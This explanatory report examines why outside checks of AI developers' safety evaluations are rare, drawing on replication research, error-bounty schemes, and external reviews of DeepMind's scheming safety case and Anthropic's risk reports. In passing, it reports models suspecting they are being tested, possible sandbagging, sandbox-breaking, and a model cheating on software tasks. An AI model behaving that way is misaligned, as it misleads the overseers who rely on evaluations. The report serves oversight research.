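# Incentives for independent outside scrutiny of AI developers' safety evaluations

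## What is a developer's safety evaluation, and who could check it from outside?

Companies that train advanced AI models test them for danger before release, decide what the results mean, and publish their conclusions. Outside scrutiny means that people who do not answer to the company repeat, dispute or criticise those tests.

A developer is a company that trains and releases advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A safety evaluation is a test or a structured argument for judging whether a model is dangerous or whether its safeguards work. The developer reports its evaluations in a system card, a document that it publishes with the model and that can run past 200 pages. Developers do most of this testing themselves. As of September 2026, no law required them to bring in anyone else, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

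### From a threat to a published claim

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, gives a fairly full view of the evaluation process. The process starts from a threat, and Anthropic describes two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon. CB-2 is a model that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a new weapon.

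Nobody can test either threat directly, so Anthropic picks tasks that resemble parts of it. For CB-1, it asked the model to plan how to acquire a pathogen from end to end. Anthropic had set 0.80 as the threshold for concern, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two such tasks. On a multiple-choice virology test, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that evade screening by gene-synthesis companies. It met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and even "low concern" required all ten. Anthropic concluded from these mixed results that the model may cross the CB-1 threshold, and it applied the matching safeguards.

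The CB-2 conclusion is harder to trace to numbers. The model beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people at designing RNA sequences, and it beat a specialised protein model at predicting which modified virus shells would assemble. Both results passed the marks Anthropic had set for notable ability. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, mainly because the experts and non-experts who tried to plan attacks with it found few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and overconfident plans. That interpretation may well be right, but Anthropic names no score that would have forced the opposite conclusion.

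### Choices that readers cannot see into

A developer saves many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and picks which one to test. Mythos 5.1 tends to refuse dangerous biology requests, which would make it look weaker than it is, so testers generally used an earlier checkpoint without safeguards. The card's summary of findings lists the final checkpoint for all evaluations, and the earlier one is disclosed two pages later. The choice is sensible, but Anthropic says the mismatch modestly lowers its confidence. It suspects that the weaknesses that kept the model below CB-2 are somewhat worse in the earlier checkpoint than in the released model, though it saw similar weaknesses in the released model too. Outsiders cannot measure the difference because they do not have both versions.

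Prompts and test software also affect scores. Anthropic rebuilt its multiple-choice virology test for newer models and published both sets of figures. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version. They scored 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one, reversing their order. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, which is fair because every model beats the experts by a wide margin on this test. A shift of that size would matter much more for the score of 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80.

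Test scores also depend on how much effort goes into elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, which takes time and computing. On the RNA task, Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. In a separate run, it gave the model a day, two million tokens and some graded earlier attempts to learn from, and the scores rose on every measure. The card doesn't show how much further they would rise with ten times the budget. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of this kind, warns that a low score may reflect a weak model, weak elicitation or safeguards that nobody stress-tested, and that readers may be unable to tell which.

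Developers also decide what to leave out. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already exceeded the best human scores on many of them. It redacted many of its internal measures of how much AI speeds up its own research. It also said it would retire the DNA-screening test, whose results it no longer trusts to show whether the designs would work. The change log in the GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026) records updated versions of some alignment evaluations, so readers have to check which version produced each number.

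Both companies disclosed these decisions, which counts in their favour. Disclosure lets readers question a choice, but it doesn't show what the result would have been under a different one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely gives a test's precise conditions or shows whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings. A longer report does not solve this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that scores how completely developers document their tests, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a rigorous evaluation.

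The criticism that a missing or wrong result justifies depends on how it came about. An honest failure is a wrong or incomplete safety result caused by error or the limits of the method, without intent to mislead. Misconduct means fabricating, falsifying or knowingly misrepresenting results. Selective reporting means publishing favourable results and leaving out unfavourable ones, which may or may not be misconduct. An outsider can't tell from a single missing number which of these occurred.

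### Four kinds of check

Replication means repeating an evaluation to see whether it produces the reported result again. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, assessors seldom rerun everything and concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The 0.81 would be an obvious candidate. Assessors may need a near-identical checkpoint, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and even then a model's answers vary from run to run. Few outsiders could replicate a result from Mythos 5.1, because the public gets Fable 5.1, whose safeguards block risky biology tasks. The sequences in the RNA task are also unpublished to keep models from training on them, so outsiders can't rerun that test.

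Replicating an evaluation also repeats any flaw in its design. The successor models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a faithful rerun will produce the same inflated score.

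A new test of the same claim, using a method the outsider chooses, is more likely to expose such a flaw. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos 5.1 for its ability to do AI research, and Anthropic reports that the findings were consistent with its own assessment of low risk. Agreement between two methods supports a claim in a way that a rerun cannot. Disagreement is harder to interpret because someone has to work out which test was at fault, and the Frontier Model Forum cautions that outside methods vary in quality.

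An outsider can also review the developer's reasoning without testing the model. Some developers produce a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much the same form where it deals with misaligned models, meaning models that act on aims their developer did not intend. It sets out eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A reviewer looks for claims that the evidence does not support, or for places where the developer has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. A reviewer can catch a bad inference this way, but not a broken scoring script, because the reviewer never runs the test.

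Outsiders with some expertise can publicly criticise an evaluation using only the published card. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is one example. It agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the judgement rested on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemical weapons. (Two of the three rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero.) The post also estimates that the people doing the RNA task had two to ten times the model's resources, measured in money, so the model might have scored higher with a larger budget. That estimate is rough because a dollar of wages and a dollar of computing buy different things. The post acknowledges that it cannot settle the question, which Anthropic could do by publishing scores at larger budgets.

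Much outside work stops at about this depth. Most third-party assessments, Brundage and colleagues write, rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

Outside organisations can help with a test without independently checking it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped to develop some of the virology tests in the card, and the company Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA designs, but Anthropic drew the conclusions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent if the evaluators control how they choose methods, interpret results and communicate findings, without undue influence from the developer or the computing provider. One of the paper's cases is Kenya's AI safety institute, which built fraud and phishing tasks for a joint exercise of government institutes in 2025. Other institutes led the exercise, and no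 public record shows that Kenya's institute ran the models.

### Who might do the checking

Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* places evaluations on a spectrum of independence, from in-house testing through contracted research to research with no contract. The most important distinction here is whether an outsider has an agreement with the developer. An invited evaluator is an outside organisation that tests or reviews under such an agreement, paid or unpaid. An uninvited researcher tests a model without one. Some invited evaluators now carry out embedded assessments, working inside the developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced one such assessment by METR.

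Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field of outside evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Still, Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* counted 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The organisations that could check a developer's evaluation have quite different aims.

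- Academic researchers want publications that other researchers cite, and the jobs and grants that follow.
- Nonprofit evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, want to find dangerous abilities early and to influence what developers do about them. For unreleased models they need the developer's cooperation.
- Commercial evaluators want fees and repeat business. The consulting firm Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic from inside, also has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies.
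- Government institutes want measurements that officials and businesses can rely on. Their international network, NAAIMES (2026), gives its purpose as building internationally recognised ways to evaluate advanced AI.
- Rival developers want to look better by comparison. They have the skill and the computing to check one another, but Anthropic says it generally takes its figures for competitors' models from published results and only sometimes runs the tests itself.
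- Journalists and watchdogs want a story, or to hold a company to its word. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) set OpenAI's terms for outside assessors against an earlier promise by its chief executive. The magazine also disclosed that its parent company has sued OpenAI.

Another possible outside checker is an independent verification organization, a body that a government would license or designate to assess AI systems. Such organizations exist mostly in proposed legislation.

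### The incentive to check and the incentive to report

The incentive to run a check is separate from the incentive to report its results honestly. A paid consultant has a clear reason to do the work but may have little reason to publish bad news about the client. An uninvited researcher isn't paid and gets little attention for a clean result, so the temptation is to skip the check or exaggerate a small fault.

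The decision to check at all fits into a simple ledger:

expected gain = (chance of finding a fault × value of the finding to the checker) − cost of the work − expected cost of reprisal or lost access

As a hypothetical example, suppose a check costs $40,000 in time and computing. It has a 20% chance of finding a fault, which would be worth $100,000 to the checker in reputation, grants or future work. There is also a 5% chance that the developer responds in a way that costs the checker $200,000, for instance by cutting off access that the checker's other projects need.

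(0.20 × $100,000) − $40,000 − (0.05 × $200,000) = $20,000 − $40,000 − $10,000 = −$30,000

A checker who cares only about these sums won't do the check. Suppose the same finding would be worth $1 million to the public, because the developer would fix the fault or people would stop relying on a false assurance. The expected public value of the check is then 0.20 × $1 million, or $200,000, which leaves $150,000 after subtracting the cost of the work and the expected reprisal. The check is well worth doing, but nobody does it because the checker bears all of the costs while most of the benefit goes to people who don't share them.

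The invented figures also give some idea of which remedies would be large enough. A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Even if it removed the risk of reprisal entirely, the checker would still expect to lose $20,000. A grant of a little over $30,000 would make the check worthwhile, and so would a finding worth more than $250,000 to the checker. Criticism based on documents can be worthwhile even when deeper checks are not. If reading a system card closely costs $3,000, puts no access at risk and has a 10% chance of yielding a point worth $50,000, the critic expects to gain $2,000.

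The decision to report needs a separate calculation, because by then the checker has already spent the money on the check. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $60,000 for the same $40,000 of work. The evaluator earns $20,000 whatever it finds, so it runs the check. If it finds a fault, publishing would bring it $100,000 in reputation but also a 25% chance of losing future access and contracts worth $500,000. That is an expected loss of $125,000, so the evaluator is $25,000 better off staying silent. If the developer holds editorial control, meaning the power to decide what the published report says (as distinct from removing confidential details), the evaluator may not get to make that choice. The example leaves out real evaluators' consciences and their interest in a reputation for candour, but the incentive does exist in practice. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its work with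 unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies.

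## What do academic researchers gain or lose by checking other people's work?

In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton set out four norms as an ideal for science, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) takes as a starting point. Under the first three, scientists should share their findings openly, judge a claim by its method and not by its author's standing, and keep their own interests out of their work. The fourth, organised scepticism, is that the research community should test a claim before relying on it. The whole community shares this duty, and usually nobody in particular is paid to carry it out.

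Academic rewards tend to discourage researchers from checking other people's work. Credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first, as Merton described in later work, and universities and funders mostly reward new findings. A researcher who spends a year repeating someone else's experiment and confirms the result has little new to offer journal editors. One who contradicts the result has a more interesting paper, but may antagonize a colleague who could later review their grant application.

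### How often researchers check, and what they find

Replications are uncommon even for research that many people rely on. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found eligible replications for only 24 of 89 highly cited clinical studies. The replication rate for ordinary papers is probably lower, since fewer people care whether they are right.

Research on AI alignment, the effort to keep AI systems' behaviour compatible with what people want, may do no better. Navaie read ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside group's attempt to disprove its central claim. Ten papers read by one person can't establish a rate. The measure is also harsh, because a replication normally appears after the paper it tests. A fuller study of at least 30 papers is under way.

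Most of what we know about replication comes from large projects that repeat many studies. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published repeats of 100 studies from leading psychology journals. Fewer than 40% of the repeats succeeded, although 97% of the originals had reported statistically significant findings, meaning results that chance alone would rarely produce. Later projects found somewhat higher replication rates. According to *Pandora's Box*, 61% of 18 economics studies replicated, as did 62% of 21 studies in *Nature* and *Science*. Experts in these fields could predict fairly well which findings would replicate. Many of them presumably already doubted the weaker papers but had no good reason to spend months turning those doubts into a publication.

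The newest large project, SCORE, covers the social and behavioural sciences more widely. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the programme, which involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). For the replications, the organisers randomly selected papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, then looked for teams able to repeat them. They completed replications of 274 claims from 164 papers, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). Other researchers reviewed each plan in advance, and the typical replication was large enough to be almost certain to detect an effect of the original size.

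About half of the papers (49.3%) produced a significant result in the same direction as the original. Roughly 40% showed no clear effect, and nearly 10% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median effect also shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10, so a factor that had seemed to account for about 6% of the variation in an outcome now accounted for about 1%.

The figure of about half depends on what counts as success. The SCORE team tried 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest comes from pooling the original evidence with the new, which makes a successful result more likely. A failed replication also doesn't prove the original wrong, because the repeat may have differed in some way that mattered. The article gives the example of a 2009 study of political behaviour that showed people material about President Obama. Someone repeating it today has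 to choose between Obama and the current president, and that choice might change the result. Tim Parker, a biologist who took no part in SCORE, told Zimmer (2026) of The New York Times that the overall rate was in line with earlier, smaller studies.

Checking a paper takes much less work when its authors share their data and code. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) reran the analyses in 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share both. The teams reproduced more than 85% of the published claims. When they varied the analyses, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. About a quarter of the articles contained non-trivial coding errors. More experienced teams found the results less robust, so a clean report from an inexperienced team is weaker evidence that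 a paper is sound.

In *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*, Saunders compares that 85% with the 53.6% of papers that SCORE could reproduce from an older sample. The sharing rules probably explain part of the gap, though the two samples also differ in field and age. A rerun carries over any fault in the original data, and exposing such a fault usually takes a new study, which costs far more.

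### What a failed replication is worth to the person who did it

Given these odds, a researcher who looks for a fragile result has a good chance of finding one. The shortage of checks therefore has more to do with what a finding is worth and what the researcher loses by pursuing it. One rough measure of a finding's worth is whether anyone changes their behaviour after reading it.

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed the citations of 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that failing to replicate reduced a paper's citations by an average of 14% over 14 years, and that the loss grew over time. An earlier study described in *Pandora's Box* had a more discouraging result. Across three replication projects, papers that failed to replicate drew more citations than those that succeeded, and the difference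 did not change after the projects published their results.

These two findings can both be true, because a paper can lose a seventh of its citations and still attract more attention than a sounder paper. Clark and colleagues studied more failures and tracked each paper over time, so their estimate of a modest decline seems more reliable. A formal retraction has a much larger effect, cutting citations to less than half, according to *Self-correction in science*. Without a retraction, the original author loses little, and most readers treat the paper much as they did before.

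A critique may get much less attention than the work it criticizes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Position*, a paper on how machine-learning research corrects its mistakes. A published critique of a well-known 2019 article on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool an AI model) has 2% as many citations as the article. In another case, a researcher found that a new training method had looked good only because its inventors had set up the standard method badly for comparison. He said publicly that the field would not value a paper on this, and he documented it only on Twitter.

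### What critics risk

Most critics risk nothing worse than wasted time and an angry colleague, but occasionally one is sued. Three professors, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, examine the data behind published studies on their blog, Data Colada. In 2021 they raised concerns about several papers by Francesca Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School. Harvard investigated and put Gino on leave, and the bloggers published posts alleging that four of the papers contained fake data. Gino, who denies misconduct, sued Harvard and the bloggers in August 2023, alleging that they had conspired to damage her reputation and career. Bloomberg Law's *Harvard Professor's Defamation Claim Tossed by Federal Judge* (2024) put the claim at $25 million.

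In September 2024 Judge Myong Joun dismissed every claim against the bloggers, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino's Defamation Charges Against Harvard* (2024). Their lawyer said afterwards that scientific conclusions based on disclosed facts should never have been the subject of a libel claim. The result is somewhat reassuring for critics who can publish their evidence with their conclusions, but less so for those who have to keep the evidence confidential.

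Winning still took the bloggers 13 months, and supporters gave more than $378,000 to a crowdfunding appeal for their defence. While waiting for the ruling, Data Colada told readers that a victory could be appealed and that a defeat would take the case into discovery, where each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In July 2025 Joun declined to make Gino pay the bloggers' legal bills. He had found the defamation claims weak, according to Poets&Quants' *Francesca Gino Wins a Round in Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (2025), but the bloggers would have had to show that Gino had sued in bad faith.

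Gino's case against Harvard went on longer. The university revoked her tenure in 2025, and in November 2026 Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight remaining claims. He stressed that he was not deciding whether Gino had committed misconduct, according to Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*. Gino has since asked him to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract, and Harvard's defamation claim against her is still pending, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*.

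Some academics warned that the suit would discourage others from looking into misconduct. That is plausible but hard to measure, because researchers who keep quiet leave no record. Some researchers are also less able than others to afford being a critic. Three professors with a popular blog crowdfunded $378,000, which a doctoral student who had spotted the same anomalies probably could not have done.

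### Paying and crediting people who check

The ERROR programme at the University of Bern pays reviewers to check highly cited papers, mostly in psychology, for mistakes in code, statistics and references. Its co-founder, the psychologist Malte Elson, borrowed the idea from bug bounties, the rewards that technology companies offer for reports of flaws in their software. In Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, Elson says of the present system, "We cannot seriously rely on coincidental discovery of errors."

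Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* describes a programme that pays reviewers at least $285 even if they find no errors. The fee rises to more than $1,000 for significant errors, with another $2,835 if the review leads to a recommendation to retract the paper. The programme planned to cover more than 100 papers in four years. Assuming a plausible 20 hours per review, the minimum fee works out at about $14 an hour and a $1,000 fee at $50. Few experts would do it for the money alone, but the fee means that reviewers now get something for a review that finds no errors.

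ERROR also pays the researchers whose papers it reviews. They have to agree to the review, and both they and the reviewer earn a bonus even when the errors are minor, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. Elson's team expects most published research to contain some mistakes and wants researchers to get used to admitting them, according to *The ERROR project*. An author who has made an honest mistake therefore has a small reason to welcome the review.

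Because ERROR requires authors' consent, a lawsuit is much less likely, which matters more than the fees. If a critic puts the chance of being sued at 1% and the cost of a defence at $400,000, the expected cost is $4,000, roughly the most that a reviewer could earn from ERROR. But authors with the most to hide can refuse consent, so ERROR's results will probably make the literature seem more reliable than it is. Finding an error also doesn't guarantee a correction. In an early case, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack reviewed a paper by Jan Wessel, and the journal's editor decided that it needed no correction.

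The Center for Scientific Integrity runs a newer scheme, the Ctrl-Z Award, which offers $2,500 to scientists who discover an error and see it corrected. It has separate categories for junior and senior researchers, and the first round of nominations closed in May 2026. A prize like this costs little to run, but researchers can't count on winning it when they decide whether to start a check.

The Institute for Replication, founded by the economist Abel Brodeur, rewards researchers with authorship for checking published work. At its replication games, small teams spend a day rerunning a paper's analysis and testing whether the result holds under reasonable changes. A day is enough only because the data and code are already available. A single check would be hard to publish, so the institute pools many of them into one large paper and offers the participants co-authorship. Brodeur and colleagues'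 study of 110 articles appeared in *Nature*, and co-authorship of a paper there is worth a good deal more to a young economist than $285.

Registered reports address a different obstacle, journals' preference for positive results. In the papers that SCORE examined for this purpose, 89.6% of the reported results were statistically significant, far more than one would expect if researchers published everything they tried. A journal that offers registered reports reviews a study's plan before anyone collects the data and commits to publishing the outcome, whatever it is. A researcher planning a replication then knows that even a dull result will be published. However, the format doesn't ensure that anyone will cite the paper, and it doesn't reduce the resources the work requires.

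### Machine learning's attempts to reward criticism

Machine learning, the academic field closest to the developers, publishes mainly through conferences, which makes corrections harder. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the biggest conferences, unlike journals, have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no standard way to attach a correction. Reviewers get a few weeks to judge a submission, and NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025. A paper on a method called Doc2Vec has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from comments scattered around the internet.

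Their remedy is a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the main conferences, with the same prestige as ordinary papers. A submission would have to challenge a central claim of an influential paper, provide evidence that reviewers can verify, and avoid personal attacks. The criticized researchers would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. The track would also cover reproducible results that don't support the conclusion drawn from them. For instance, several prominent papers had predicted that AI models would degrade badly as they trained on the output of earlier models. The experiments were sound, but they assumed that each new model learned only from the latest model's output. With a realistic mix of real and generated data, the problem largely went away.

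One objection is that good criticism already gets published. A 2021 paper showing that much of the apparent progress in one branch of machine learning was illusory won an award at a major conference. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers fare worse in review because reviewers often don't care about the work being criticized or, less commonly, have ties to it. They concede that much of their evidence is anecdotal. Several of them also wrote refutations cited in the proposal, so they would benefit from the track they propose. Their diagnosis may still be right, but this is a reason to want better data on how critical papers fare in review.

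A more serious worry is that refutations can also be wrong. One team announced that a defence against adversarial examples did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and revised the claim. Rewarding refutations would presumably produce more wrong ones as well as more good ones, so the proposal gives the original authors a part in the review.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018 as a community experiment in which volunteers tried to reproduce published papers. Some university courses, including one in Amsterdam, built their teaching around it, so many of the early checkers were rewarded with a course grade. The organisers have since increased the rewards, because reproducibility studies score badly on novelty, the field's usual standard. They moved publication to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a respected journal, in 2023 and held their own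 conference at Princeton in 2025. The challenge became an official track at the NeurIPS conference in 2026, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*.

Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the journal has to accept a paper before a committee checks that it suits the track. NeurIPS welcomes failures to reproduce as much as confirmations, but the accepted papers don't appear in its proceedings, so they carry a little less prestige than main-track papers. NeurIPS also asks for studies of work published in leading machine-learning conferences and journals since 2025. System cards aren't published in those venues, so an academic who reran a developer's safety evaluation from one could not be sure of qualifying.

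### What makes checking possible anyway

Academics still catch one another's mistakes, though not for the pay. Tenure helps, because a university can't easily dismiss a professor for making enemies. Harvard's rule allows it to remove tenure for "grave misconduct or neglect of duty", which does not include annoying a colleague. Tenure also protects the accused. Harvard received the allegations against Gino in 2021 and did not revoke her tenure until 2025. Students and researchers on short contracts lack this protection, although they do much of the practical work of reproducing results.

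Shared data and methods make up for some of that, because they let someone without money or standing check a result. Thomas Herndon was a graduate student when he tried to reproduce an influential study of government debt and economic growth by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. They gave him their data, and he found errors that weakened the result. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the errors but maintain that their overall conclusion is sound. Herndon became well known for the check, which is rare, but he could not have done it without their spreadsheet.

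Critics of an academic paper can also appeal to the journal's editor, who didn't write the paper and can print their comment, attach a correction or retract the paper over its authors' objections. Editors are often slow, and they sometimes side with the authors. Critics of a system card have to appeal to the developer that published it, which decides for itself whether to correct it.

Finally, academics have rivals who gain when a result is overturned. The researchers who challenged the predictions that models would degrade when trained on their own output showed what happens under different assumptions, which counted as a discovery rather than just a failed replication. They got credit for being first, and their work also gave the field a check on the earlier predictions.

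## How often are safety evaluations checked by outsiders, and with what result?

Navaie found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent check, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 27.8% for the share of papers that do. Such checks are very unlikely to be standard practice, but as many as a quarter of papers could still have one. If one paper in ten cited a check, about 35% of random samples of ten papers would contain none that did.

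That interval accounts only for chance in which papers were chosen, not for mistakes by the one person who read them. Only three of the papers covered safety evaluation or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), so the pilot is weak evidence about developers' own system cards. Nine of the ten papers openly discussed their limitations, so disclosing limitations doesn't seem to lead outsiders to investigate them.

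*Evaluation Cards* has a much larger count, though mostly of standard public benchmarks rather than the custom tests in system cards. Of 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. That party was often an outsider, and developers were the sole source for only 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Different settings may explain many of these gaps, but someone who sees only one score can't tell whether there is a gap.

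Outsiders often test models, as the Belfer Center's count of 449 reports indicates. The best-documented cases of outsiders testing or reviewing a developer's safety claims number about ten.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. The conclusion follows if both the reasoning and the test results hold, so a critic has to show that one of them is wrong.

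Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, attacked both. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months working from public documents. Their only contact with DeepMind was to clarify the main claim at the start and to invite comments on a draft near the end. They reviewed the reasoning and did not test the model. DeepMind had released its tests, so the reviewers could conceivably have rerun them, but they do not list a rerun among their steps.

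The reviewers found some of the safety case's wording unclear before they assessed its evidence. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to release the model or had written it as research.

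The first step of the argument rests partly on DeepMind's claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which it inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues respond with two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed bad code that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual controls, not stealth.

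CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold. A defender of the safety case could reply that both incidents were accidents and that colleagues might have stopped someone who meant harm. DeepMind's claim as worded would still be wrong, because anyone able to cause a disaster by mistake could presumably also do it deliberately.

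For the second step, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the dangerous abilities than if it had them. Suppose a model without exceptional stealth fails the tests 90% of the time, and a model with it fails 45% of the time because the tests miss the skill or the model hides it. A failure is then only twice as likely from a model without that skill, so it should raise someone's confidence that the model lacks it from 50% to about 67%. The reviewers gave no such numbers because the inputs would have been too subjective. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. One reason was that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

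The reviewers also gave arguments for the opposite conclusion. One is that overseeing an AI differs from overseeing an employee, because an AI works faster and can produce more than people have time to review. Another is that safety assessments in aviation and nuclear power always cover the organisation that built the product as well as tests of the product.

This is a demanding standard for what may have been a research paper, and Barrett and colleagues concede that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. They show that the safety case's argument doesn't establish its conclusion, but they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Their review also came late, about eleven months after a safety case that DeepMind had meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. In their conclusions, they mention no change that DeepMind made in response.

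### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had far better access when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For the first report, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR (2025). For the next, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also shared a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

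METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it had reservations about the reasoning. Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios that the model might recognise as tests, and it had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. In METR's own results on one set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice its predecessor's rate, although METR cautions that the comparison was not rigorous. METR was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment.

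Anthropic revised the report within a week of receiving METR's draft review. METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, and the main conclusion stayed the same.

During the exchange, Anthropic also told METR privately that its experiments on how well Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. Ordinary readers could not have seen this. The error probably made the model look more dangerous than it was, which is better than the reverse, but it left METR slightly more worried about unnoticed faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

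METR next reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three people said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

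The claim that all five respondents changed their answers was not accurate. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of them had never directly answered the question. METR had made the same claim in its own sabotage review and caught the error only on a second look. The other 15 respondents had said only that the chance was below 50%, the lowest option on the form, so their answers would have looked just as reassuring if each had put the chance at 40%.

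METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but called the evidence for it inadequate. METR (2026) writes that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any risky field of research. Anthropic could not have had that record when it decided to release the model, which is when a safety evaluation matters most.

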